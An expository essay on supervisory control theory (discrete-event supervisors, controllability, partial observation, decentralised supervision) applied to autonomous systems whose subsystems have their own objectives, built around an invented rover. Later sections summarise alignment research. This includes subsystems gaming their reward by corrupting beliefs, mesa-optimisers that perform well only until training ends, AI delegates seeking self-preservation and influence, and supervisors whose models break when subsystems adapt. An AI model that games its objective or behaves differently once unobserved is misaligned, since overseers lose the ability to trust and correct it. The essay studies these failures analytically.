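# Supervising an autonomous system whose subsystems have their own objectives

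## Supervisors, subsystems and objectives

Supervisory control means governing a system through parts that already run on their own. In a power station, automatic controllers run the pumps and valves, and an operator watches them and occasionally steps in. In a parcel company, an office sets the routes, and the drivers handle the traffic themselves. The operator and the office are supervisors. Each observes the other parts and restricts, commands or rewards them so that the whole system meets a goal. The controllers and drivers are subsystems, which choose their own actions based on what they observe.

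Much of the engineering theory treats subsystems as machinery whose operation must be kept within bounds. The problem changes when a subsystem has its own objective, which is a standard for choosing actions that can diverge from the goal of the whole system. A driver paid a bonus per parcel has such an objective, as does a heating controller that holds one temperature regardless of what else needs the battery. When several such subsystems share a battery, it is no longer obvious that a supervisor can get the result the designers intended.

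### The feedback loop

Control theory starts from a loop. A device measures something, chooses an action based on the measurement and a goal, acts, and then measures again. The new measurement reflects the device's last action and everything else that has happened since. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) call the three steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. Their running example is a thermostat that keeps an office building within two degrees of 20 °C. The loop also has to run fast enough for the job, so a thermostat that reads the room once a year would fail however good its heater.

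Engineers call the thing under control the plant. Antsaklis (2011), in *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited*, divides an autonomous system into a plant and a controller, and warns that the line between them can be hard to draw. It is even harder to draw with a supervisor, because the supervisor's plant is everything it acts on, including subsystems with small feedback loops of their own.

Feedback lets a system tolerate surprises. A heating timer that runs from six to nine every morning is an open-loop device because it acts without measuring, so it can't correct for an open window or a cold snap. A thermostat corrects for both, within limits, without needing to be told which occurred. Antsaklis traces the first feedback mechanism on record to the water clock of Ktesibios, in the third century BC.

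### Two meanings of supervisory control

The phrase "supervisory control" has grown up in two research communities, and they mean rather different things by it.

In human factors research, the supervisor is a person. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, derive the term from an analogy with a manager of staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, a human operator sets the initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it intermittently and receives information from it, while the computer closes the feedback loop through its own sensors and effectors. A looser sense also covers a computer that only condenses data for the operator or expands the operator's commands into detailed ones, with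 no feedback loop of its own. The operator may be unable to tell the two kinds apart, since everything passes through the computer in both cases.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the human supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning for the next plan. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. They acknowledge that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information.

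The other meaning comes from the theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began in the early 1980s, where the supervisor is a program that restricts what a machine may do next. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a plant by the order of its events, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. The supervisor observes the events so far and disables some of those that could come next. It can disable only controllable events and has no way to prevent uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that the word "supervisor" was chosen to distinguish an agent that disables events from a conventional controller, which forces them.

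In this theory, the supervisor can only rule events out, and the plant determines which of the remaining events occurs. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, start from this restriction and add a power to force certain events ahead of the uncontrollable ones. The standard starting point is still the division of events into those the supervisor can disable and those it cannot, as in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026).

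In a small example from Ramadge and Wonham, two independent users share a single resource, and each is idle, requesting it or using it. In one of the nine joint states, both users are using the resource at once. To exclude this state, a supervisor only has to block each user's step from requesting to using while the other is using the resource, and it does not need to control anything else the users do.

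The supervisor is a human operator who gives commands in one tradition and a program that forbids actions in the other. Some designs also let the supervisor change a subsystem's objectives. In *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness* (2020), a supervisory controller guides low-level control loops towards system-wide goals, for example by adjusting their objective functions. Many supervisors, including the parcel company's office, cannot change their subsystems' objectives.

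### Autonomy and control

"Autonomous" and "in control" both sound like simple properties that a thing has or lacks. Neither is, on the definitions that suit this subject.

*Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy*, a later paper by Antsaklis, defines autonomy more briefly as a system's ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties, so describing a system as autonomous requires naming both. A thermostat, for example, is autonomous only in controlling room temperature in ordinary weather. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and in his 2011 report Antsaklis grades it by how little outside intervention the system needs. A car and its driver, as one system, can keep the car in its lane unaided, but he describes the car's own systems at the time as only semi-autonomous for that goal.

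Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, any of which will do. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without anyone's action. A lottery winner was not in control of winning, because nobody can win reliably. A goal that requires travelling faster than light does not count, because it is not plausibly attainable.

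This definition is broader than the usual engineering one, in which control means making an output behave as desired by manipulating an input. It is useful here because it ties control to results. A supervisor that dependably gets the result through well-chosen incentives is in control of the mission even if it commands nothing, whereas one whose subsystems obey every command is not if the mission fails. Chin and colleagues make the same point with their delivery company, which mostly uses constraints and bonuses instead of controlling its drivers directly.

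Watson and Brezovec, who build on Luhmann's theory of social systems, hold that an outsider can at most perturb a system whose subsystems have their own objectives, and that control is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues discuss this view at some length and disagree. They argue that a person has control in every meaningful sense if they understand how a system responds and can perturb it so that it reliably moves towards a desired outcome. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it depends mostly on reliability, and whether a supervisor can steer self-directed parts reliably has to be established case by case rather than by definition.

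### A rover with ten power slots

In an invented example, a rover is exploring a cold plain, far from anyone who could repair it. Its driving subsystem selects the actions that cover the most ground, its instrument subsystem selects the actions that complete the most measurements, and its heating subsystem keeps the electronics near a set temperature. The rover's mission is to survey a particular ridge and still be working the next morning, but none of the subsystems has this as its objective. All three draw on one power supply with ten slots. A supervisor, which is responsible for the mission, grants the slots, and a subsystem that receives a slot keeps it until its task ends.

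A convenient way to write down a subsystem's objective is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the subsystem prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, economists usually use a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, for which an agent prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. *Coordination and Communication of Autonomous Subsystems in Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) gives each subsystem a utility function of this kind, which depends on the state of the system and on the control actions. A simple special case is a negative quadratic, where utility falls with the square of the distance from a target.

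For the rover's heater, the function might be

U = −(T − 10)² − 4p²

where T is the temperature of the electronics in degrees Celsius and p is the number of slots in use. The first term penalises distance from a target of 10 °C, and the second is a charge for power. Suppose that one evening the electronics would settle at −10 °C without heating, and that each slot adds five degrees. With no slots the score is −400. With three slots the temperature reaches 5 °C and the score is −25 − 36 = −61. A fourth slot would bring the temperature exactly to the target, but the charge for power then lowers the score to −64. So the heater requests three slots and stops five degrees short.

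The formula has no term for the ridge, so the heater would request the same three slots even on an evening when the rover needed all of them to climb out of a ditch. The formula also doesn't imply that the heater wants anything in the way a person does. Chin and colleagues use the language of goals functionally, much as one says that a company wants profit. A utility function is the same sort of description, summarizing which actions a subsystem will select.

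The published system most similar to the rover is probably the space vehicle in Antsaklis's 2011 report. Its controller has three levels. When the pilot wants a satellite repaired, the top level turns the task into orders for a robot arm to go to the satellite, open the hatch and make the repair. The middle level breaks each order into smaller movements, and the lowest carries them out with stored control algorithms. Status reports travel upwards, and each level can alter the parameters of the one beneath it. Lower levels must clear some actions with a higher authority, but keep enough independence to deal with failures quickly. This design differs from the rover in that the robot arm's goals come from the levels above it, as parts of the repair, and the arm has no competing score.

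*Coordination and Communication of Autonomous Subsystems in Cyber Physical Systems* comes closer on that point. Its coordinator observes the states and actions of all the subsystems but not their utility functions, and it influences each subsystem only by adding a reward to that subsystem's utility. The paper leaves for later work the case in which the subsystems' dynamics affect one another. That case matters a great deal on the rover, because the heater cannot use a slot that goes to the wheels.

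### The question, and three ways to fail

The supervisor can observe certain things, can make certain interventions, and has a mission goal, defined as a set of final states that count as success. Under what conditions is there a rule for choosing interventions from observations that reliably brings the rover to one of those states, while every subsystem continues to select actions by its own objective?

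A supervisor can fail because it lacks the means to act. For example, driving might hold six slots and the instrument three when the temperature drops, leaving one free when the heater needs three to save the electronics. The supervisor correctly identifies the danger and the remedy but cannot recall any slots. Chin and colleagues give the simpler example of a heating system too weak for a blizzard. They describe this as a shortage of requisite variety, the range of responses a regulator needs to match its disturbances.

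A supervisor may also be able to control how slots are allocated but not know enough to choose well. Suppose four slots are free, and the instrument and the heater each request all four. Two would be enough for either task, so granting two to each would serve the mission. But how much power a task needs is private information, which the supervisor can learn only from the subsystem's reports or behaviour. Guessing is unsafe because a task that needed four slots might stall on two, and a stalled task keeps the slots it has.

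The remaining failure is in the goal itself. If the mission orders require all ten slots for driving until dusk and also a warm electronics box throughout, and warmth takes even one slot, no state satisfies both requirements. Or the supervisor might rank reaching the ridge above finishing the survey, finishing the survey above a full battery, and a full battery above reaching the ridge. It would then have a reason to switch whichever goal it was pursuing. Chin and colleagues' list of goal-setting failures includes self-defeating goals and groups that cannot come together to choose a goal.

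These cases differ in whether new equipment would help the supervisor. The power to recall slots would solve the supervisor's problem in the cold snap, and an accurate meter on every task would solve it in the case of the two requests. Neither would help a supervisor whose set of successful states is empty.

Chin and colleagues count misalignment as a separate way to lose control, whether a subsystem's goal conflicts with that of the level above it (vertical) or with another subsystem's (horizontal). For the rover, it makes more sense to treat misalignment as part of the problem's set-up. The three subsystems' objectives differ from the mission's from the start, and the mission may still succeed. These differences cause it to fail when the supervisor cannot restrain or redirect the subsystems, or cannot tell when it should.

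In practice the failures are hard to tell apart, and the rule that subsystems keep their slots makes this worse. Suppose the supervisor grants the instrument four slots in the morning because of an inflated request. By noon the supervisor has worked out that two would have been enough, but it can no longer take the extra slots back. Anyone who examined the rover at noon would blame the slot rule, although the mistake was made in the morning, when the supervisor could not know that the request was inflated.

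## What classical supervisory control guarantees and assumes

For one class of systems, an engineer can calculate whether a supervisor can keep the plant within set limits and, if so, generate the supervisor by algorithm. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) reduced the question to finding the largest set of acceptable behaviours that a supervisor can enforce. The theory does not model why an event occurs, so it is easy to apply to a rover whose heater has its own objective, but this also limits how useful the answer is.

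### Events, strings and disabling

The theory represents the plant as an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for an event. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey gives the example of a machine that is idle, working or down. Once it starts work, it either finishes and becomes idle again or breaks down and waits for repair. Any path through the diagram from the initial state gives a string of events, such as start, finish, start, break down. The set of all these strings is the plant's language, written L(G) for an automaton G, and it contains every sequence of events that can happen in the plant.

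A supervisor is a rule that takes the string of events so far and returns the set of events that may come next. This set must always include every uncontrollable event. Because the rule depends on the whole string, the supervisor can treat the same state differently depending on how the plant reached it.

The designer marks the states that count as finished work. For the machine, this is the idle state. A supervised plant is non-blocking if, from every state it can reach, some sequence of events leads to a marked state. A non-blocking plant never reaches a dead end, but it is not guaranteed to ever follow such a sequence.

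### The controllability condition

The specification is a second language, K, which contains the strings the designer is willing to accept. To complete an acceptable string, the plant has to pass through its beginnings, so the theory also uses K̄, the set of all beginnings of strings in K, including the complete strings themselves. If Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, K is controllable when

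K̄Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄

The left-hand side is the set of sequences that the plant can actually produce and that consist of an acceptable beginning followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition requires each of these sequences to be an acceptable beginning as well, so no event that the supervisor cannot prevent may take the plant outside the specification.

Ramadge and Wonham prove that if K is not empty and contains every beginning of each of its sequences, a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable. A similar theorem for completed tasks guarantees that the supervised plant is non-blocking as well. It also requires K to include any finished task the plant passes through on the way to another task in K.

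Many specifications fail the test, but the theory then substitutes the largest controllable part of the specification K, called the supremal controllable sublanguage. This largest part always exists because combining two controllable parts of K gives another controllable part. The supervisor that enforces it is called maximally permissive, because it allows every string that any supervisor could safely allow. Wonham and colleagues point out that if supervisors did not have to be maximally permissive, they could often satisfy a specification trivially by disabling every controllable event. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, give an algorithm that finds the sublanguage by repeated trimming, in at most mn rounds for a plant with m states and a specification with n. The sublanguage can be empty, in which case no supervisor can keep the plant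 within K.

The survey illustrates all this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can close every door but one, which only the cat uses. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The algorithm produces a supervisor that has only two states and needs no information about the cat's intentions toward the mouse. When both animals are at home, either may leave. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and limits the mouse to the rooms from which it can get back.

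### The rover that may not drive and heat at once

Suppose the rover's wiring would fail if the wheels and the heater drew current together, so the specification is that the rover must never drive and heat at once. Leaving the power slots aside, the model needs four events (drive-start, drive-stop, heat-start and heat-stop) and four joint states (neither running, driving, heating, and both), of which only the last is illegal.

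If the supervisor can disable both starts, it disables heat-start during driving and drive-start during heating, and allows either when both are off. It doesn't need to control the stops, because stopping never leads to the illegal state.

Now suppose a thermostat switches the heater on, so that heat-start is uncontrollable and can occur whenever the heater is off. The string "drive-start" is acceptable, but heat-start can follow it and break the specification, so K fails the controllability condition. To find K's largest controllable part, the algorithm has to remove every string in which the rover drives, since the heater could come on during any drive. This leaves only the heater switching on and off while the rover stands still.

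The maximally permissive supervisor for this rover disables drive-start forever. If the marked state is the one with everything off, the result is also non-blocking, so the supervisor satisfies every condition of the theory even though the rover never surveys the ridge. A designer could avoid this by specifying that every completed task must include the drive to the ridge. The largest controllable part of the specification would then be empty, and the designer would learn before launch that no supervisor could do the job. The supervisor lacks the means to act, which a switch on the heater would provide. The power to force events, which Reniers and Cai add to the theory, would also work if the supervisor could stop the wheels before the heater came on.

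### Events the supervisor cannot see

So far the supervisor has observed every event. If it cannot observe some events, two different histories can look the same to it, and it has to treat them alike. A specification is observable if no event is acceptable after one history and unacceptable after another that looks the same. Ramadge and Wonham show that, for a specification K that contains every prefix of its event sequences, a supervisor that observes only some events can produce exactly K if and only if K is both controllable and observable.

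Suppose the rover's supervisor has both switches again but no longer receives reports of the heater's events. It cannot tell a rover at rest from one whose heater has just come on. The specification is therefore not observable, because the supervisor should allow drive-start in the first case and disable it in the second. The supervisor could forbid heating and let the rover drive freely, or forbid driving and let the heater run freely. Each policy is safe, and neither could allow anything more without becoming unsafe. But allowing everything that either policy allows would let the rover drive while the heater is on.

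This example has no single best supervisor, and the same is true of partial observation in general. Wonham and colleagues add that a designer would usually not know where to look for even one of the several maximal solutions. A common workaround is to accept only "normal" specifications, for which the supervisor can always tell from its record whether the history so far is acceptable. Every specification has a largest normal and controllable part, but the supervisor can then disable only events it can observe. That part may therefore be empty even when a less restrictive solution exists.

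### Several supervisors

One reason to use several supervisors is the size of the plant's state space. Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm takes a reasonable time relative to the number of states in the plant, but each added component multiplies that number. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰ joint states, or almost ten million. Calculations on this scale can be feasible. Wonham and colleagues cite a supervisor for the patient table of an MRI scanner, whose model has over six billion states, although they say that realistic industrial applications are still few.

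Splitting the task among several supervisors often helps. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts from it, with rules about overflow, underflow and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states. A few very small supervisors, each enforcing one rule, produce the same behaviour. However, two supervisors that are each non-blocking can block when they operate together, because each may prevent every way of finishing that the other allows.

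When components share no events, an algorithm can decide in reasonable time, without building the joint automaton, whether a supervisor can prevent more than a given number of them from using a resource at once. According to the survey, even one event common to the components rules out a fast algorithm for the general problem. A battery cut-out that halted all the rover's subsystems at once would be such an event.

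Supervisors that work separately may also observe different things. Suppose one of the rover's supervisors controls drive-start and observes only the wheels, while the other controls heat-start and observes only the heater. Once the heater is on, the first supervisor should disable drive-start, but it cannot observe the heater. The specification is therefore not co-observable, though it would be if both supervisors could observe all four events. Co-observability requires that whenever the specification rules out a controllable event, at least one supervisor able to disable that event can determine from its own observations that it must. Local supervisors can produce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if the specification is both controllable and co-observable.

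Checking a given specification for co-observability is fairly quick, but deciding what to do when the check fails is much harder. Tsitsiklis showed that even for a single supervisor with partial observations, deciding whether any solution exists is computationally intractable in general. *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) extends this result to several supervisors. If the supervised system must also be non-blocking, no algorithm can decide in every case whether suitable local supervisors exist.

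Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved a result of this kind, starting with observation alone. Suppose several observers each record some of the events and pool their records after the run. The specification is jointly observable if the pooled records always show whether the run was acceptable. On the rover, one observer might record "drive-start, drive-stop" and the other "heat-start, heat-stop". Without a common clock, these records fit both a run in which the heater came on after the drive and one in which it came on halfway through. The rover's specification is therefore not jointly observable. But Tripakis proved that with two or more observers, joint observability is undecidable in general, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every plant and specification. A related problem of decentralised control is also undecidable.

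Tripakis explains in *Decentralized Observation Problems* that when there is only one observer, an algorithm can both check the property and build the observer, which needs only finite memory. Wonham and colleagues report that the general problem with multiple supervisors remains undecidable when they communicate with delays, whether or not the delays have an upper limit.

### Supervising an agent through a simpler model

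Another way to manage size is to give the supervisor a coarser description of the plant. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) does this for an agent whose behaviour is given as a program. In its example, the agent delivers a parcel from a warehouse to a café. The detailed model contains individual roads, unloading and the customer's signature, while the abstract model contains only routes, deliveries and delays. The specification requires the parcel to arrive and, because it is a priority shipment, never to be delayed.

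Route C passes through a place where bad weather or road maintenance may delay the parcel. These delays are uncontrollable, so the maximally permissive supervisor forbids route C and lets the agent choose between two roads on the remaining route. The supervisor can make this decision in the abstract model. It then only has to work out which detailed actions to permit, one abstract action at a time.

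This works only if control at the abstract level corresponds to control at the detailed level. Banihashemi and colleagues give a small example where it does not. Abstract action α consists of a detailed step a followed by an uncontrollable step u₁, and abstract action β consists of the same step a followed by an uncontrollable step u₂. A supervisor can allow α and forbid β in the abstract model, but to allow α in the detailed model it has to permit a, and then it cannot prevent u₂. They therefore assume "local controllability", which means that the supervisor can enforce a choice among abstract actions in the detailed model exactly when it can do so in the abstract one. Under this assumption and some technical ones, the abstract and detailed methods give the same maximally permissive behaviour.

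Local controllability is a demanding assumption when subsystems have their own objectives. A supervisor may permit the rover's instrument to take a "short measurement", but if the instrument decides between a short and a long measurement only after switching on, the supervisor has authorised both.

### Restricting a learner

A supervisor can also restrict a subsystem that is still learning. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. To be sure of finding the best policy, it normally has to keep trying every action in every state. A supervisor that bans some actions could therefore leave it with a worse policy.

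Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks when a supervisor can avoid this. The learner moves around a four-by-four grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the supervisor forbids two moves to the right in a row. After moving right once along the top row, the learner can't immediately do so again, but it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then move right. The rule restricts its path without permanently closing off any action. But if the learner may move right only immediately after moving down, it can never try moving right in the top row, because no downward move ends there.

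Chen proves that the supervisor preserves the optimum if and only if, for every action in every state other than the goal, there is at least one permitted way to arrive in that state and take that action. Checking this condition in advance requires a known environment in which each action always has the same result. The supervisor must also be able to block every action, which rules out uncontrollable events.

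The supervisor preserves the best policy for the unrestricted problem. That policy may break the rule the learner followed during training, because the rewards never included the rule. The supervisor therefore has to stay in place after training if the rule still matters. This result is useful to a designer who wants to restrain a subsystem without changing its objective, but the subsystem does not learn the supervisor's objective.

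### What the theory assumes

The guarantees depend on a correct model of the plant, a fixed set of events, a specification written in advance, and a plant that doesn't change its behaviour in response to the supervisor. Subsystems with their own objectives undermine some of these assumptions more than others.

The specification is least affected when subsystems have their own objectives. Ramadge and Wonham assume that it is available and leave open how to write it. A designer can forbid driving and heating at once without knowing either subsystem's objective. Omissions become more harmful, though, because a subsystem with an objective may use whatever freedom the specification leaves it, whereas an ordinary machine repeats its work cycle even if the specification omits details.

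The assumption that the set of events is fixed holds only as long as each subsystem chooses among actions the designer has listed. Suppose the rover cleans its wheels by spinning them, and the driving subsystem learns that a long cleaning session also moves the rover forward. The rover can then travel without a drive-start event, so disabling drive-start won't stop it. Banihashemi and colleagues make a similar assumption when they require everything the agent does to be part of some action in the abstract model.

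The other two assumptions are connected. In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, a supervised plant "operates as before", except that it cannot produce the disabled events. Suppose engineers study the rover's logs and find that it always sets off as soon as the heater stops. It drives for forty minutes, rests, and often drives again. The electronics stay warm for an hour after heating, so the heater has never come on during the first drive, but it has sometimes come on during the second. The engineers build this pattern into the model. The maximally permissive supervisor now allows one drive after each heating, which is far better than allowing none.

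The driving subsystem selects the actions that cover the most ground. Because it now gets only one drive per period of heating, it extends the drive to ninety minutes, and the heater comes on after an hour, during the drive. The supervisor has disabled everything it should have, and the model matched the logs perfectly. But the supervisor's restrictions changed how the driving subsystem behaves, so the model is no longer correct.

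### Treating choices as uncontrollable events

A good reply to this example is that the engineers should not have treated a habit as a physical limit. If a subsystem is free to choose, they can include all its possible choices in the plant model and classify the ones they cannot prevent as uncontrollable. The theory already allows this. Wonham and colleagues say that uncontrollable events may come from chance or from the system's own "volition", and Banihashemi and colleagues use them for behaviour that has to remain autonomous.

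This reply works for safety. The controllability condition covers every string the plant can produce, however unlikely, so it doesn't matter whether an event results from bad luck, an objective or a deliberate response to the supervisor. As long as the model includes everything the subsystems can do, the supervisor will keep them within the specification.

The guarantee limits the behaviour the supervisor can permit. Once the engineers accept that a drive could last more than an hour, the heater could come on during any drive, and the maximally permissive supervisor again forbids driving altogether. In the parcel example, the supervisor likewise forbids route C because a delay is possible, even if delays happen only once a year. It would also forbid the route if a depot there held parcels back for reasons of its own, however rarely. The theory in this form has no probabilities, so an event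 that a subsystem would almost never choose counts as much as one it chooses every day. A designer who knows the subsystem's objective may be able to rule out some of these events and allow more behaviour, but the guarantee then depends on being right about the objective and about how the subsystem will pursue it under supervision.

Treating choices as uncontrollable events also does little to ensure that anything gets done. Non-blocking means only that the plant can still reach a marked state. If a machine breaks down and is repaired by chance, it may be reasonable to expect it to reach one eventually, but a subsystem with an objective may prefer not to. In the maze, the cat can always go home, so the supervised system is non-blocking. But if the cat prefers another room and stays there, the mouse remains shut in its own room indefinitely. The supervisor cannot make the cat leave, because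 it can only disable events.

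## When a subsystem has an objective of its own

A cat that stays in a room because it is warm there and a cat that stays because it is asleep produce the same string of events, but different things would make them leave. If a radiator came on in the home room, the first cat might go home, while the second would keep sleeping. An automaton does not represent this difference, though the information would be useful to a supervisor that needs the cat to leave.

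### Two conditions

A subsystem has an objective of its own if it meets two conditions. First, it picks whichever available action scores highest, or close to highest, by some standard, and it switches when the situation changes so that a different action scores best. Second, that standard can diverge from the system-level goal. In at least one situation the system could meet, the subsystem picks an action that serves the goal less well than another it could have taken.

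The two conditions distinguish a subsystem's own objective from an assigned subgoal, and neither depends on where the standard came from. In Antsaklis's space vehicle, the robot arm opens the hatch because a higher level ordered it to. Suppose the satellite drifts out of reach. If the arm gives up because the order covered the hatch only as part of a repair, it has no objective of its own. If it keeps finding new ways to stretch towards the hatch while the battery drains, it has one, even though the order came from a higher level.

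A proxy measure is a quantity that someone uses to judge whether a goal has been met. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company pays a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A dishonest driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. The number of scans is the company's proxy but not the driver's objective, since the driver would take doorstep photographs instead if the company began to pay by those. A proxy becomes a subsystem's objective only when the subsystem uses it to choose its actions, for instance when engineers have built it in as the score.

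Regular behaviour isn't enough to show that a subsystem has its own objective either. A heating timer runs for the same hours even with all the windows open. The rover's forty-minute drives looked equally fixed in the logs, but the driving subsystem made them longer once the supervisor limited the number of drives.

### Four test cases

A thermostat minimally meets the first condition. It has only two actions, on and off, and it switches between them to keep the room near the set temperature when someone opens a window. Whether it meets the second depends on what surrounds it, not on how it works inside. In an office building whose only goal is a comfortable temperature, the thermostat's standard is the same as the building's goal, so the thermostat has no objective of its own. The same device on a rover with a single battery does have one.

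Chin and colleagues say that a thermostat has no goals of its own, because a person outside it sets the temperature. They call anything that can set goals an entity, and anything an entity uses to reach its goals a system. By these definitions, the thermostat is a system and the parcel driver is a sub-entity, meaning an entity inside a larger one. In the sense used here, a subsystem can have an objective of its own whoever sets it, so both the thermostat and the driver can have one.

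The rover's heater passes easily, because it adjusts its request to the temperature and takes no account of the mission.

The third case is a learned module that searches over plans. Suppose engineers produce a rover's driving software by training many networks and keeping whichever covers the most ground. The winning network compares possible routes and takes the one with the highest internal score. That score could be anything that rose with distance during training, such as the number of wheel turns. Nobody would notice the difference on firm ground, but on loose sand the wheels can spin and raise the score while the rover stays where it is. This module has an objective that nobody assigned, even though it may have performed flawlessly in training.

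A government agency is harder to judge because it consists of people with objectives of their own. An agency responsible for promoting farm products passes the test if it finds another way to promote them when one way is blocked, and keeps promoting them even when the government as a whole would do better if it stopped. But if it stops whenever its budget is at risk, protecting the budget is a better candidate for its objective, regardless of its written mandate.

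### Where such objectives come from

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines subsystem alignment as the problem of building a unified agent whose subsystems do not work against it or each other. Conflict can arise from the ordinary practice of breaking a task into subgoals. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may spend much of its time making money, so it creates a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent might then suggest plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more.

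The obvious remedy is to keep the subgoal tied to its purpose. A longer treatment published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of a house-building agent with a subsystem for stairs. The subsystem should pursue stairs only as part of building a house. But if it has to carry the whole goal of building a house, the agent contains a second house-builder and the problem is no smaller. In practice, the subsystem gets a pointer to the goal, such as a measure of success or the approval of the wider system.

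A subsystem can game the objective it is given, because it is difficult to reward it for doing X without also rewarding it for convincing the rest of the system that it is doing X. MIRI illustrates this with a deliberately crude agent made of two subsystems. One tries to hold accurate beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find that corrupting the beliefs is the easiest way to get a good score. MIRI therefore recommends designs that are robust to relative scale, meaning that they don't depend on the subsystems being similarly powerful. A supervisor that is safe only while it can outsmart its subsystems does not meet this standard.

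The third source is search. When programmers don't know how to solve a problem, they often have a computer search a large space of possible programs for one that performs well. That program may itself be an optimiser, as with the driving module. MIRI calls the original search the base optimiser and an optimiser that it finds a mesa-optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's objective must have helped with the base objective in the cases the search checked, or the search would not have selected it. It also has to be easier to pursue than the base objective, since running the same search again would be pointless. So it will tend to be a good rule of thumb that differs from the base objective somewhere. For example, if the base objective is to make pizza, the mesa-optimiser's objective may be to produce kneaded dough.

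Small differences between training and use can then matter a lot, because a capable optimiser may find and exploit them. A mesa-optimiser that models the search might do well on the base objective only to be kept, and stop pursuing that objective when it detects that training is over.

MIRI concedes that subsystem alignment might not be very hard for parts that people design completely or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly. The rover's heater is one of these parts, since its formula has two terms and a designer could add a third for the ridge. Search is a harder case because testing gives weak assurance about what it finds. MIRI gives the example of a program that should output only ones, where a single zero would be a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Some programs of length L print ones for a very long time before printing a zero. The longest such delay is a form of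 the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. An observer would have to watch an arbitrary program of length L for that long to be completely sure of it. Averaging over all programs of length L helps very little, because there are only exponentially many of them.

This result concerns engineers who need to be certain about a module they cannot inspect. Those who can read the module, or who can accept moderate confidence, are in a better position. Still, the result shows that a long clean record alone is poor evidence of what an unreadable module selects for.

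### Conflict inside systems that work

Conflicts between a system's goal and its subsystems' goals are common outside software. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that a system that delegates parts of a goal may fail to achieve it even if the goal is correctly specified, because the delegates have their own goals and because the parts may not add up to the original goal.

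His biological case is the human gut. People in effect delegate some of their digestion to bacteria. The bacteria get food and a place to live, and the person gets more nutrients than they could extract alone. But evolution has shaped the bacteria to multiply, not to keep the person comfortable. When a course of antibiotics kills many of them, the survivors tend to multiply out of control and can cause diarrhoea. Their objective hasn't changed, but they have lost the competition that held them back. No supervisor had arranged that competition, and the person probably never knew about it.

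Hendrycks describes an institutional case from 2010, in which the US Department of Agriculture ran a marketing campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese, to support the dairy industry. At the same time, the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat, and therefore less cheese. Both agencies were carrying out tasks the same government had given them, but their campaigns counteracted each other. A supervisor that compared each agency with its own brief would have found both doing their jobs. To see the problem, it would have had to look at both campaigns together and have some view of how much cheese the government wanted people to eat.

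Hendrycks expects the same from AI agents that delegate to other AI agents, and thinks the delegates may also seek to preserve themselves and gain influence. *Intrasystem Conflict Causes*, an appendix to a textbook on AI safety, adds that such conflict may stop an AI system from behaving as a unified agent.

The analogy with evolution is open to dispute. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that genes have "interests" only because their own future frequency depends on what they do, generation after generation. A language model in use is different, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is a good reason not to assume that every AI subsystem will try to survive and spread. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's account, which requires only a search that keeps whatever performs well. The wheel-turning module, for example, leaves the rover in the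 sand even though it has no stake in its own survival.

### Vertical and horizontal alignment

Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if acting on one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if it puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other if it has no effect on the other. They apply these terms only where the goals overlap. For example, a driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter to the parcel company as long as the driver practises outside working hours.

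Chin and colleagues give the example of a driver who steals his truck and everything in it. He is misaligned vertically, with the company above him. They also describe two managers who are misaligned horizontally, with each other, because one keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while the other keeps hiring to raise output. Each manager serves a goal that the company really has. The cheese campaigns conflicted in the same way. Chin and colleagues also mention two Amazon booksellers whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than $23 million and neither could sell it.

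They also count some plain errors as vertical misalignment, including the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter after a ground software file used the wrong units. By the definition above, that file had no objective of its own, because it did not adjust anything to keep its figures in imperial units, and correcting it once would have been enough.

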